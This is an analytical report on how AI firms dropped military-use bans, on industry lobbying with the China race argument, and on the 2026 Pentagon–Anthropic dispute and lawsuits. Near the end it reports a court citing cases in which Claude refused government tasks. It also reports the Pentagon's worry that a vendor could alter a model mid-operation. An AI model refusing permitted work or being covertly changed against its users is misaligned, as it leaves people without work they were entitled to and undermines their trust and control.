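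Meta had a commercial reason to make that case at the time. After the Reuters story, Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could effectively stop American developers from publishing their models. He said the bill was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024). McCaul and Clegg both argued from competition with China but disagreed about whether models like Llama should be published. Fortune (2024) interpreted Clegg's post as perhaps above all an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one.

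The work at Oracle, Scale AI and Lockheed Martin was already under way when Clegg described it, so Meta must have been planning for longer than three days. This suggests that ChatBIT did not cause the exception, though the Reuters story may have affected when Meta made its announcement and how Clegg worded it.

### The Palantir and Anduril partnerships

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude on Palantir's platform for secret data. In the press release, Palantir promised faster analysis of large amounts of data and "decision advantage". Its chief technology officer gave the example of an insurance company that had cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours, and said the government would now get the same "asymmetric AI advantage". The companies did not name an opponent. Anthropic's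 statement came from its head of sales and partnerships, who talked about efficiency.

OpenAI and Anduril, a maker of military drones and other weapons, made a very different case in their release of 4 December, which included the full race narrative and most of the argument about China. They said "the accelerating race between the United States and China" made this "a pivotal moment" (Anduril, 2024). They warned that if the United States gave ground, it could lose the technological edge on which its security had rested for decades, and that adversaries without its commitment to freedom might use AI to threaten other countries. The partnership was meant to give the Pentagon the best AI available.

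OpenAI shares responsibility for the passage on China because it issued the release jointly with Anduril, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not repeat the passage in his own quotation. He spoke of "U.S.-led efforts to ensure the technology upholds democratic values" and of protecting American military personnel. The work itself also had little to do with the race with China. OpenAI's models were to help Anduril's systems detect, assess and respond to drones and other aircraft that threaten American and allied forces, and an army needs that defence against anyone who can buy drones.

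The companies did not announce a change in OpenAI's rules or explain how the work fitted them. Shooting down an unmanned drone injures nobody, which may be why they started there. But they also listed "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats, and helping to shoot down a crewed aircraft means helping to kill its crew. This is close to what Suchman predicted in January. Some employees were concerned, according to the headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI* (2024). In the release, the companies promised "robust oversight" and protocols that emphasised trust and accountability, but gave no details.

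### Google replaces its list

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 principles, which included a list of applications it would not pursue, with three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google's *Responsible AI*, a post mainly about the company's annual report on responsible AI, described the change as an update and did not mention that the list had been removed.

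The press quoted the passage on "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which Google also wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". The post does not mention China. The sentence about democracies closely resembles OpenAI's from the previous October. Both companies wanted democracies to be guided by freedom and respect for human rights, though OpenAI also listed fairness where Google listed equality. Neither company had to name China for American readers to think of it.

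Google gave other reasons first. AI had grown from a niche research topic into one that billions of people use, and bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published frameworks that companies could follow. These reasons explain why Google would revise a document from 2018, but not why it dropped the ban on weapons in particular. The remark about competition comes closer, because Google went on to say that companies and governments with democratic values should create AI that "supports national security".

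Google kept some limits. It said its work would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that it would go ahead only where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Its 2018 rules had applied that test to projects with a material risk of harm and had excluded weapons outright. The test now applies to all projects, including weapons, and Google decides whether they pass. Google also said it would consider whether a customer needed specially developed technology or only widely available general-purpose products. This would make it easier to sell ordinary cloud and AI services to an army than to build something for it.

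Human Rights Watch objected that voluntary rules cannot replace law. Google's promise to respect international law does not resolve this objection, because outsiders could check a project against the company's old list of prohibited uses but can hardly check it against a private judgement about benefits and risks. The appeal to democratic leadership does not resolve it either, since a democracy can lead in AI and still ban some kinds of weapon by law.

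### Anthropic's pause pledge and OpenAI's principles of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause AI development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes caused by AI. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version required the company to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that requirement. The pledge would have slowed Anthropic's research, but it did not limit how soldiers could use Claude.

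The rivals Anthropic had in mind were companies. It wrote in the policy, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that if one AI developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. A Chinese developer would count as a competitor too, but in this argument a competitor is dangerous if its safeguards are weak, wherever it is based.

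The reasoning is still almost the same as in the China argument, with companies in place of countries: restraint by one party achieves nothing if the others carry on, and it lets the worst of them get ahead. Competition among American firms would therefore have given them a reason to drop promises that put them at a disadvantage, even if China had no AI industry.

OpenAI came closest to stating the China argument on its own behalf in July 2026. In its new principles for national security partnerships, it warned that authoritarian states might acquire advanced AI while America and its allies had to do without it, which could shift the global balance of power away from democracy, human rights and the rule of law. This covers the first three premises of the China argument, although OpenAI still wrote of "authoritarian states" rather than China.

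The principles permit much more than the October 2024 statement suggested. OpenAI no longer categorically excludes offensive military operations or uses related to targeting, though it promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the targeting process. Humans do not have to approve every action, as long as they make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other limits within which the system operates. OpenAI still prohibits mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", and uses that evade the law or oversight.

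OpenAI attributed the change to new AI capabilities, better safeguards and "the global threat environment". OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the company held listening sessions with staff and asked David Kris, a national security expert, for his independent judgement. It also says that many of the most consequential questions should be decided through the democratic process, not by companies alone. That reason for dropping a company's own limits does not depend on America having rivals.

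### The texts compared

| Text | Earlier rule | New rule | Remaining bans | Reason given | Mentions of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies, January 2024 | No "weapons development", no "military and warfare" | No harm to oneself or others | Weapons, injury, destruction of property, communications surveillance | Clarity; work with DARPA | None |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Same policy for governments as for others | Selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence | Weapons, disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations | Benefits to government and the public | None |
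| OpenAI, October 2024 | Policy of January 2024 | No change; internal review of each partnership | Harming people, destroying property, developing weapons | Democracies should lead and deter adversaries | None |
| Clegg for Meta, November 2024 | No military use of Llama | US defence agencies and their contractors may use it | Military use by others | US security; American models as world standard | Two |
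| Palantir and Anthropic, November 2024 | Exceptions of June 2024 | No change announced | Not discussed | Efficiency, "decision advantage" | None |
| Anduril and OpenAI, December 2024 | Policy of January 2024 | No change announced; anti-drone work begins | Not discussed | Protecting troops; race with China | One |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, no surveillance against international norms | Three broad aims; benefits must outweigh risks | Illegal use; breaches of international law and human rights principles | Wider use of AI; global competition; democracies should lead | None |
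| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | No such pledge | Not a rule on use | Other developers would go ahead | None in the passages on competitors |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Statement of October 2024 | Offensive operations and targeting possible after review | Mass domestic surveillance, force without human judgment, evading law or oversight | Democracies need AI if authoritarian states have it | None |

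The two public statements that name China, a blog post and a press release, appeared within a month of each other. No company mentioned China in the rules themselves.

### Contracts, the election and employees

Contracts are the most obvious other motive. By late 2023 the Pentagon had identified more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, and OpenAI's old ban would have kept it out of nearly all of that business. Fortune (2024) reported in October that OpenAI was quietly pitching its products to the military and had hired from Palantir. Suchman and Myers West pointed to Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its tools.

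Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the company planned to let customers such as the Defense Department use Claude in cyber operations, with a human in the loop. An unnamed source said that more capable and reliable models had made such uses safer to allow, and that the change could increase government adoption. Meta's financial interest was less direct. It gave Llama away, so it had more to gain from staying free to publish its models than from selling to the Pentagon.

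The profit motive and the China argument are hard to separate because the Pentagon wants AI partly to compete with China. A company that cares only about revenue will still end up serving that competition, and its salespeople will cite it. Revenue explains the companies' decisions at least as well as China does. It also explains why OpenAI and Google removed general bans when narrower exceptions would have met the security need they described.

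Donald Trump's victory on 5 November 2024 does not explain most of these changes. OpenAI had removed its ban ten months earlier, Anthropic had made its exceptions in June, and Meta announced its own the day before the vote. Palantir and Anthropic announced their service two days after the vote, but it was already running, so they must have agreed on it earlier. Only the Anduril deal and Google's change came late enough for the election to have mattered much. Google published its new principles two weeks after Trump took office. The new government may have made that decision easier, but nothing in Google's post suggests this. Both parties already wanted to compete with China in AI, so companies could expect the government to welcome such changes whoever won.

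Employees had forced Google to adopt its limits in 2018, and NBC San Diego recalls that Microsoft employees campaigned against a $480 million army contract for augmented-reality headsets. If staff had still had that much power in 2024, companies would have found it harder to loosen their rules. There is little evidence of what employees thought by then. OpenAI considered its employees' views worth hearing, since it held listening sessions, but it did not publish what they said or what it changed as a result. Fear of another revolt might also explain why OpenAI and Google announced so little about the bans they removed.

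### What a stated reason can prove

A public statement is good evidence of what a company wants others to believe about its decision, but weaker evidence of why the company made it. Clegg would have written roughly what he did if Meta opened Llama to the Pentagon because it feared China. He would also have written it if Meta mainly wanted to protect its freedom to publish models, since China was the best argument available in Washington.

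A company's silence about China does not prove much either. Google may have avoided naming China for diplomatic or commercial reasons. Anthropic left China out of its June announcement, yet a few months later Amodei published his proposal for an "entente" of democracies. The people who made these decisions surely thought about China, but we can't tell from that whether they would have decided otherwise if they hadn't.

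The timing of the changes is a little more evidence that rivalry with China doesn't fully explain them. China published its national plan in 2017, and the NSCAI made the China argument at length in 2021, but Meta still banned military use when it later released Llama 2. Language models had become much more useful by 2024, when the rules changed, so withholding them from the military had plausibly become a greater disadvantage. But their usefulness also made military contracts more valuable to the companies.

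A company that wanted to keep America ahead of China would open its models to the United States and its allies and keep the ban for everyone else. Meta's exception fits this description, and Anthropic's comes close. OpenAI's change in January 2024 and Google's in February 2025 do not, because both companies deleted a general rule without adding one that distinguished American forces from others.

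Competition with China is most convincing as a reason when a company acts on it against its own interests. Meta had a chance to do so after ChatBIT. If its main concern had been the PLA, it might have stopped publishing its models, or at least the most capable ones. Clegg instead argued that competition with China was a reason to keep publishing them.

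## Studies of how the AI industry has used the China argument in lobbying

The companies did not mention China in most of the statements that loosened their limits on military use. They mentioned it much more readily when they wanted something from the government. Researchers have found that technology companies and their lobbyists cited Chinese competition to argue against privacy rules, antitrust bills, safety tests and copyright limits, and to argue both for and against selling chips to China.

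The broadest study is *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance at Cambridge, with Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They trace how the industry has used the race narrative since 2017 to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Lu presents much of the material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, submissions to the government and the views of China specialists. Because Lu's history relies on selected examples and does not count all lobbying, it shows the range of policies companies have invoked China to support, but not how often they lobby without mentioning China.

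The main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that also funds the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. As Lu discloses, Open Philanthropy funded two research institutions, CSET and RAND, that appear to have shaped President Biden's policy of restricting China's access to advanced chips. The foundation also gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Lu nevertheless criticises the ideas behind that policy, along with those of Trump's advisers.

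### Military budgets

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told him in a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that "America Must Win the AI War." Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI and Palantir, both Pentagon contractors, pushed for a larger Pentagon budget for AI. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

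The two companies profited from the fear of China, but this does not show that they created it. In 2019 Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, had urged technology companies to work with the military on AI and warned them of China's ambitions.

### Zuckerberg and Altman

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, used the argument in April 2018, when senators questioned him about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind them. His notes for the hearing, which a photographer captured and the AI Now Institute quotes, included a reply to any proposal to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". He had prepared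 the point as a defence, though he may also have believed it.

Altman's case raises more doubt about whether he was sincere. In 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, according to a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that when officials pressed him for a source, he replied, "I've heard things." An official who investigated the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*.

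There is good evidence that Altman could not support his claim. The allegation that he knew it was false rests on one official's judgement, and he may instead have believed a rumour. Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford who studies the race narrative, describes on the podcast Computer Says Maybe how such a rumour could have started. She says some American readers of China's 2017 plan thought it called for AGI because of a mistranslated term that more likely referred to general-purpose models.

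### Safety rules and OpenAI's submission of 2025

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The website suggests that Andreessen Horowitz expected the China argument to persuade voters, but it isn't evidence of why Newsom vetoed the bill.

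The campaigns have since become larger and better funded. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz started a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". By May 2026, according to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, a group backed by tech figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. Others suggested that Chinese propaganda was partly behind local opposition to data centres. Experts told Semafor that it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving that opposition, though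 Chinese state media probably exploited it.

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in the proposals it submitted for Trump's AI Action Plan in March 2025. According to Lu, OpenAI invoked China in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. Abiri quotes OpenAI's description of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic also referred to China's progress in its submission, while Google wrote of a "global AI competition" that policy would decide.

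OpenAI had not mentioned China when it removed its ban on military use in January 2024. That decision needed no one else's approval, whereas in March 2025 OpenAI was asking for favours from a government preoccupied with China. The China argument looks most like an addition in the copyright proposal, since OpenAI would want free use of copyrighted text even if China had no AI industry. Still, Chinese developers might gain an advantage by ignoring copyright, and in that case the argument would be sound.

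### Antitrust and privacy

A 2023 AI Now report traced the argument through two older disputes. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, responded to concern about the size of American tech companies by saying that China would not break up its own. In 2021 the CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper against several antitrust bills before Congress. The paper argued that one bill would force American companies to share data with others, including foreign ones, and that another would restrict their mergers but not those of foreign rivals. Twelve former defence officials then signed a letter with similar wording. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

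The complaint about mergers has some merit, because a law that binds only American companies can put them at a disadvantage. But someone equally worried about China can draw the opposite conclusion. In a July 2021 executive order, Biden wrote that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". Even the NSCAI considered the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness because it left start-ups with fewer ways to grow. Sandberg's prediction also looks weaker in hindsight, because within a few years the Chinese government was enforcing antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's largest technology companies.

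In 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that a proposed federal privacy law could make American companies less competitive while the country was in "a global race with China". People who argue this way often assume that Chinese companies can do as they like with personal data. AI Now answers that China has a growing body of data protection law, while the United States has no general federal privacy law. AI Now does not claim that China enforces its rules well or that they restrain the state's own surveillance. Chinese companies therefore do face rules, but an American company could still be at a disadvantage if its Chinese rivals can get data from the government.

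AI Now says that industry interests are "cynically" promoting the China argument against antitrust. The documents show who paid for it and what they wanted, but there is little evidence of what they believed. In a later report, AI Now describes a shift from using the argument to resist regulation to using it to seek government support for data centres and other infrastructure.

### Both sides of the chip dispute

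Training and running advanced AI takes specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted their sale to China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tighter limits. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that he told an event in September 2025 that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own.

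Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need them. But the disagreement also reflects different expectations about AGI. Those who expect AGI soon, and think whoever builds it first will gain lasting dominance, have good reason to keep the chips from China even if this eventually helps Chinese chipmakers. If AGI is distant, as several of Trump's officials believe, countries are competing for the world market, and a country wins by getting everyone to use its products.

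Anyone who cites the need to beat China as a reason to sell it the chips, or to withhold them, therefore also needs to explain what winning consists of and how the policy contributes to it. The same applies to anyone who gives that reason for dropping a use restriction.

### McInerney on racial imagery

Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) argues that American talk of an AI arms race repeats old racial fears of China. One is the idea of a "clash of civilizations", which the political scientist Samuel Huntington made famous in 1993. If culture divides China and the United States, and not just their governments' policies, cooperation looks hopeless. Another is the "Yellow Peril", the fear among Europeans and Americans that Asians would overrun or control them. McInerney adds "techno" because the fear now involves machines. She compares it to the American panic over Japanese industry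 in the 1980s, when writers portrayed the Japanese as devious and uncannily good with technology.

McInerney also worries about harm to people in the United States. Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, was murdered in 1982 during the panic over Japan. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which was meant to catch Chinese spies in American research institutions. McInerney sees both as examples of a habit of treating people of Asian descent as agents of a foreign power.

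McInerney collected her material in 2022 and 2023 through daily Google alerts on phrases such as "China US AI competition", and picked out the articles she considered relevant. This is a reasonable way to find and interpret imagery, but it cannot establish how common the imagery is. She gathered the articles as a research fellow at AI Now, for its timeline of the arms race rhetoric, so her work and AI Now's are not fully independent. The imagery may lead Americans to accept claims about China on less evidence than they would demand for claims about another country, but it has no bearing on what the PLA is building.

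### Self-interest and truth

Showing who profits from the China argument does not refute it, because companies can profit from warning about a real threat. People outside the AI companies share the worry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, published a paper warning that authoritarian powers with a lead in AI could use it for repression at home and military dominance abroad. The paper also warns of accidents, because such governments are more likely to hide failures. A writer in Lawfare criticizes how tech executives use the argument but still finds justifiable security reasons for export controls and restrictions on Chinese technology.

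Some executives accept limits on their own sales. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said at the Axios event that her company's most advanced chips "should be export controlled". Her statement is better evidence of sincerity than a request for subsidies, but it isn't conclusive, because the government already controlled those chips and Su went on to argue for exporting American technology more widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund after publishing his essays on the race, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. Lu presents the fund as an example of the narrative becoming lucrative, but someone who believed the forecast would also invest on it.

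Self-interest is still a good reason to check a claim, especially when the audience can't easily do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the tech industry to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats, had privileged access to information and stood to gain from rivalry. The comparison fits companies' claims about the power of their own models, which they know better than anyone else does. It fits their claims about China less well, because intelligence agencies usually know more about China than a chief executive does, as the officials who checked Altman's story found.

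Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Even if he is right, China could still be competing in military AI, which does not require superintelligence.

### Influence on officials

*When the chips are down* and AI Now's reports are much better evidence of what companies said than of whether it worked. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, comes closer to showing influence. Industry witnesses often described AI as a contest between countries and linked its unrestricted development to American values. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for example, asked for "precision regulation" that would govern particular uses of AI but not the technology itself. Several senators then linked AI to American values too. They may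 have learned this view from the witnesses, or already held it and found it useful to hear from an expert.

Siegel describes a more direct route in the case of Eric Schmidt, who was already advising the Pentagon on innovation when he began to warn about China in 2017. She says he essentially suggested creating the NSCAI, which he then chaired, and its report helped spread the language of competition among policymakers. She doesn't think the narrative depended on him alone, since trade relations were already deteriorating and many others were saying similar things. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says of Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

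Trump's decision to revoke Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is harder to interpret. The Lawfare article attributes it largely to the argument that regulation would stop American companies from out-innovating China. David Sacks said that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had proved Trump right. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, so R1 can hardly have been the reason for his decision.

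The clearest report of successful persuasion concerns Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden's export rules. Trump's Commerce Department had banned its sale to China. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, personally convinced Trump to lift the ban by arguing that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips. The administration also had a financial reason to agree, because it planned to take 15% of the revenue from such sales.

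## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule and its dispute with Anthropic

In 2024 and 2025 companies loosened their own rules, and their lobbyists cited China when they wanted something from the government. In 2026 the Pentagon told AI companies to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the US military use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the maker's own policy says. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk. This is a legal finding that a supplier endangers defence systems, and it can bar the supplier from military contracts.

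### Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the clause in a memorandum setting out his department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He called the military's adoption of AI "a race" in which the United States already had a lead, and told commanders that "speed wins". He said they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend, so Hegseth was in effect telling the armed forces not to wait for fully reliable models.

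Much of the memorandum is about removing delays. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also launched seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another, a platform called GenAI.mil, was to give three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading American models.

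The order on contracts comes near the end of the memorandum, in a paragraph where Hegseth also attacks "social ideology" in AI models. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The word "lawful" rules out less than it may seem to, because some limits on military AI are the Pentagon's own policies, such as its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite those without asking Congress. In the same paragraph, Hegseth told his AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum.

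Hegseth wrote of "adversaries" and an "AI arms race" but did not name China or any other country, and he did not mention rivals in the paragraph on contracts. His readers probably thought of China anyway. He presented the strategy as part of Trump's AI Action Plan, for which OpenAI had submitted proposals full of references to China.

The clearest link between China and the use restrictions comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he came to see the company's ethical limits as an obstacle to competing with rivals like China, though the mention of China is the reporter's paraphrase and may not reflect his wording. He said the dispute over autonomous weapons followed a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence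 system. The NSCAI had argued that humans without AI may be too slow to stop a missile, but that argument does not justify lifting a limit on the surveillance of Americans.

### The limits the Pentagon had accepted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, when Anthropic wrote its first exceptions for them. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputes most of the order's account.

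By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military work was already looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had not treated either ban as a security risk.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans. Once it had delivered the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see what users asked or switch the model off, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word.

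In autumn 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth's memorandum later extended to every supplier. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December, Michael and Amodei exchanged draft wording by email. Lin describes the tone as respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

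### The deadline and the designation

In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". The two men met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and said that many other vendors had never raised them.

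Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and Pentagon partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats contradict each other, because the same product can hardly be both indispensable and too dangerous to use.

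On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that wanted to dictate how the military fights. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon itself could keep using Claude for up to six months.

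The formal determination followed on 3 March. The government justified it with a four-page memorandum that Michael had written on 2 March, three days after the announcement. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on the morning of 4 March he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

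### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that an elected government should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law, and that suppliers should not have a veto, since voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions, commanders would also have to track what each one permits. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing an attack can't wait for a company's approval.

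Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". But he objected to a supplier becoming essential to military missions while keeping control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good reason to choose another supplier before relying on one, but a weaker reason to punish a supplier that offered to help with the change and whose limits the Pentagon had accepted in the original agreement.

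In an interview with Pirate Wires, a technology news site, Michael also accused Anthropic of leaking the negotiations to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win customers who dislike Trump. He said the leaks focused on two frightening subjects out of the many the two sides had discussed. According to CBS News' *Official on Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*, he also said the military had "made some very good concessions". Anthropic may well have gained customers from the dispute, but it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue, so publicity is unlikely to have been its main reason for refusing.

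### Anthropic's case

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough. Models like Claude make mistakes, and Anthropic thought the risk of a lethal mistake was too great without human supervision. He told Michael that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations.

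A manufacturer is well placed to make that argument because it has tested the product more than anyone else. But the argument supports only a temporary ban, since later models may be reliable enough. The Pentagon also runs its own tests before it uses a model, and could answer that it should judge the results itself. Hegseth's memorandum makes that answer less reassuring, because he wanted to speed up testing and accept imperfect alignment.

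Amodei told CBS News, in a remark that Pirate Wires quotes, that the law on surveillance has not "caught up". Anthropic believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that legislators did not foresee, and that using Claude for surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. If Amodei is right, a clause permitting every lawful use would not prevent these kinds of surveillance, because they are legal.

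The Pentagon's democratic objection is more persuasive on analysing citizens' data than on autonomous weapons. Whether the government may do this is a political question, and testing a model gives Anthropic no special authority to answer it. But Anthropic was only declining to supply one product for one purpose. This did not stop Congress or the Pentagon from doing anything, and Hegseth said he could buy from others.

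### Contradictory rulings

Hegseth had made the designation under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Both cases concern the same conduct, but the courts disagreed about the law and about why the Pentagon had acted.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" sabotages or otherwise subverts a national security system | Someone sabotages a product, extracts data from it or otherwise manipulates it |
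| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First order | 26 March: suspended | 8 April: left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Anthropic's free-speech claim | Accepted: the Pentagon retaliated for public criticism | Rejected: the Pentagon reacted to the failed contract talks |

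In San Francisco, the government stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models already in use. It also conceded, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust appeared in the record only after the dispute had become public, and concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing and broken the statute, but stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

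The appeals judges in Washington were more deferential and in April refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the break with Anthropic.

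*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September majority held the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, gives a critical account of the majority's reasoning. The judges considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory influence it through updates. They also cited cases in which Claude had refused tasks for the government, although Anthropic had since resolved the problem. They read the second statute as covering manipulation without malice.

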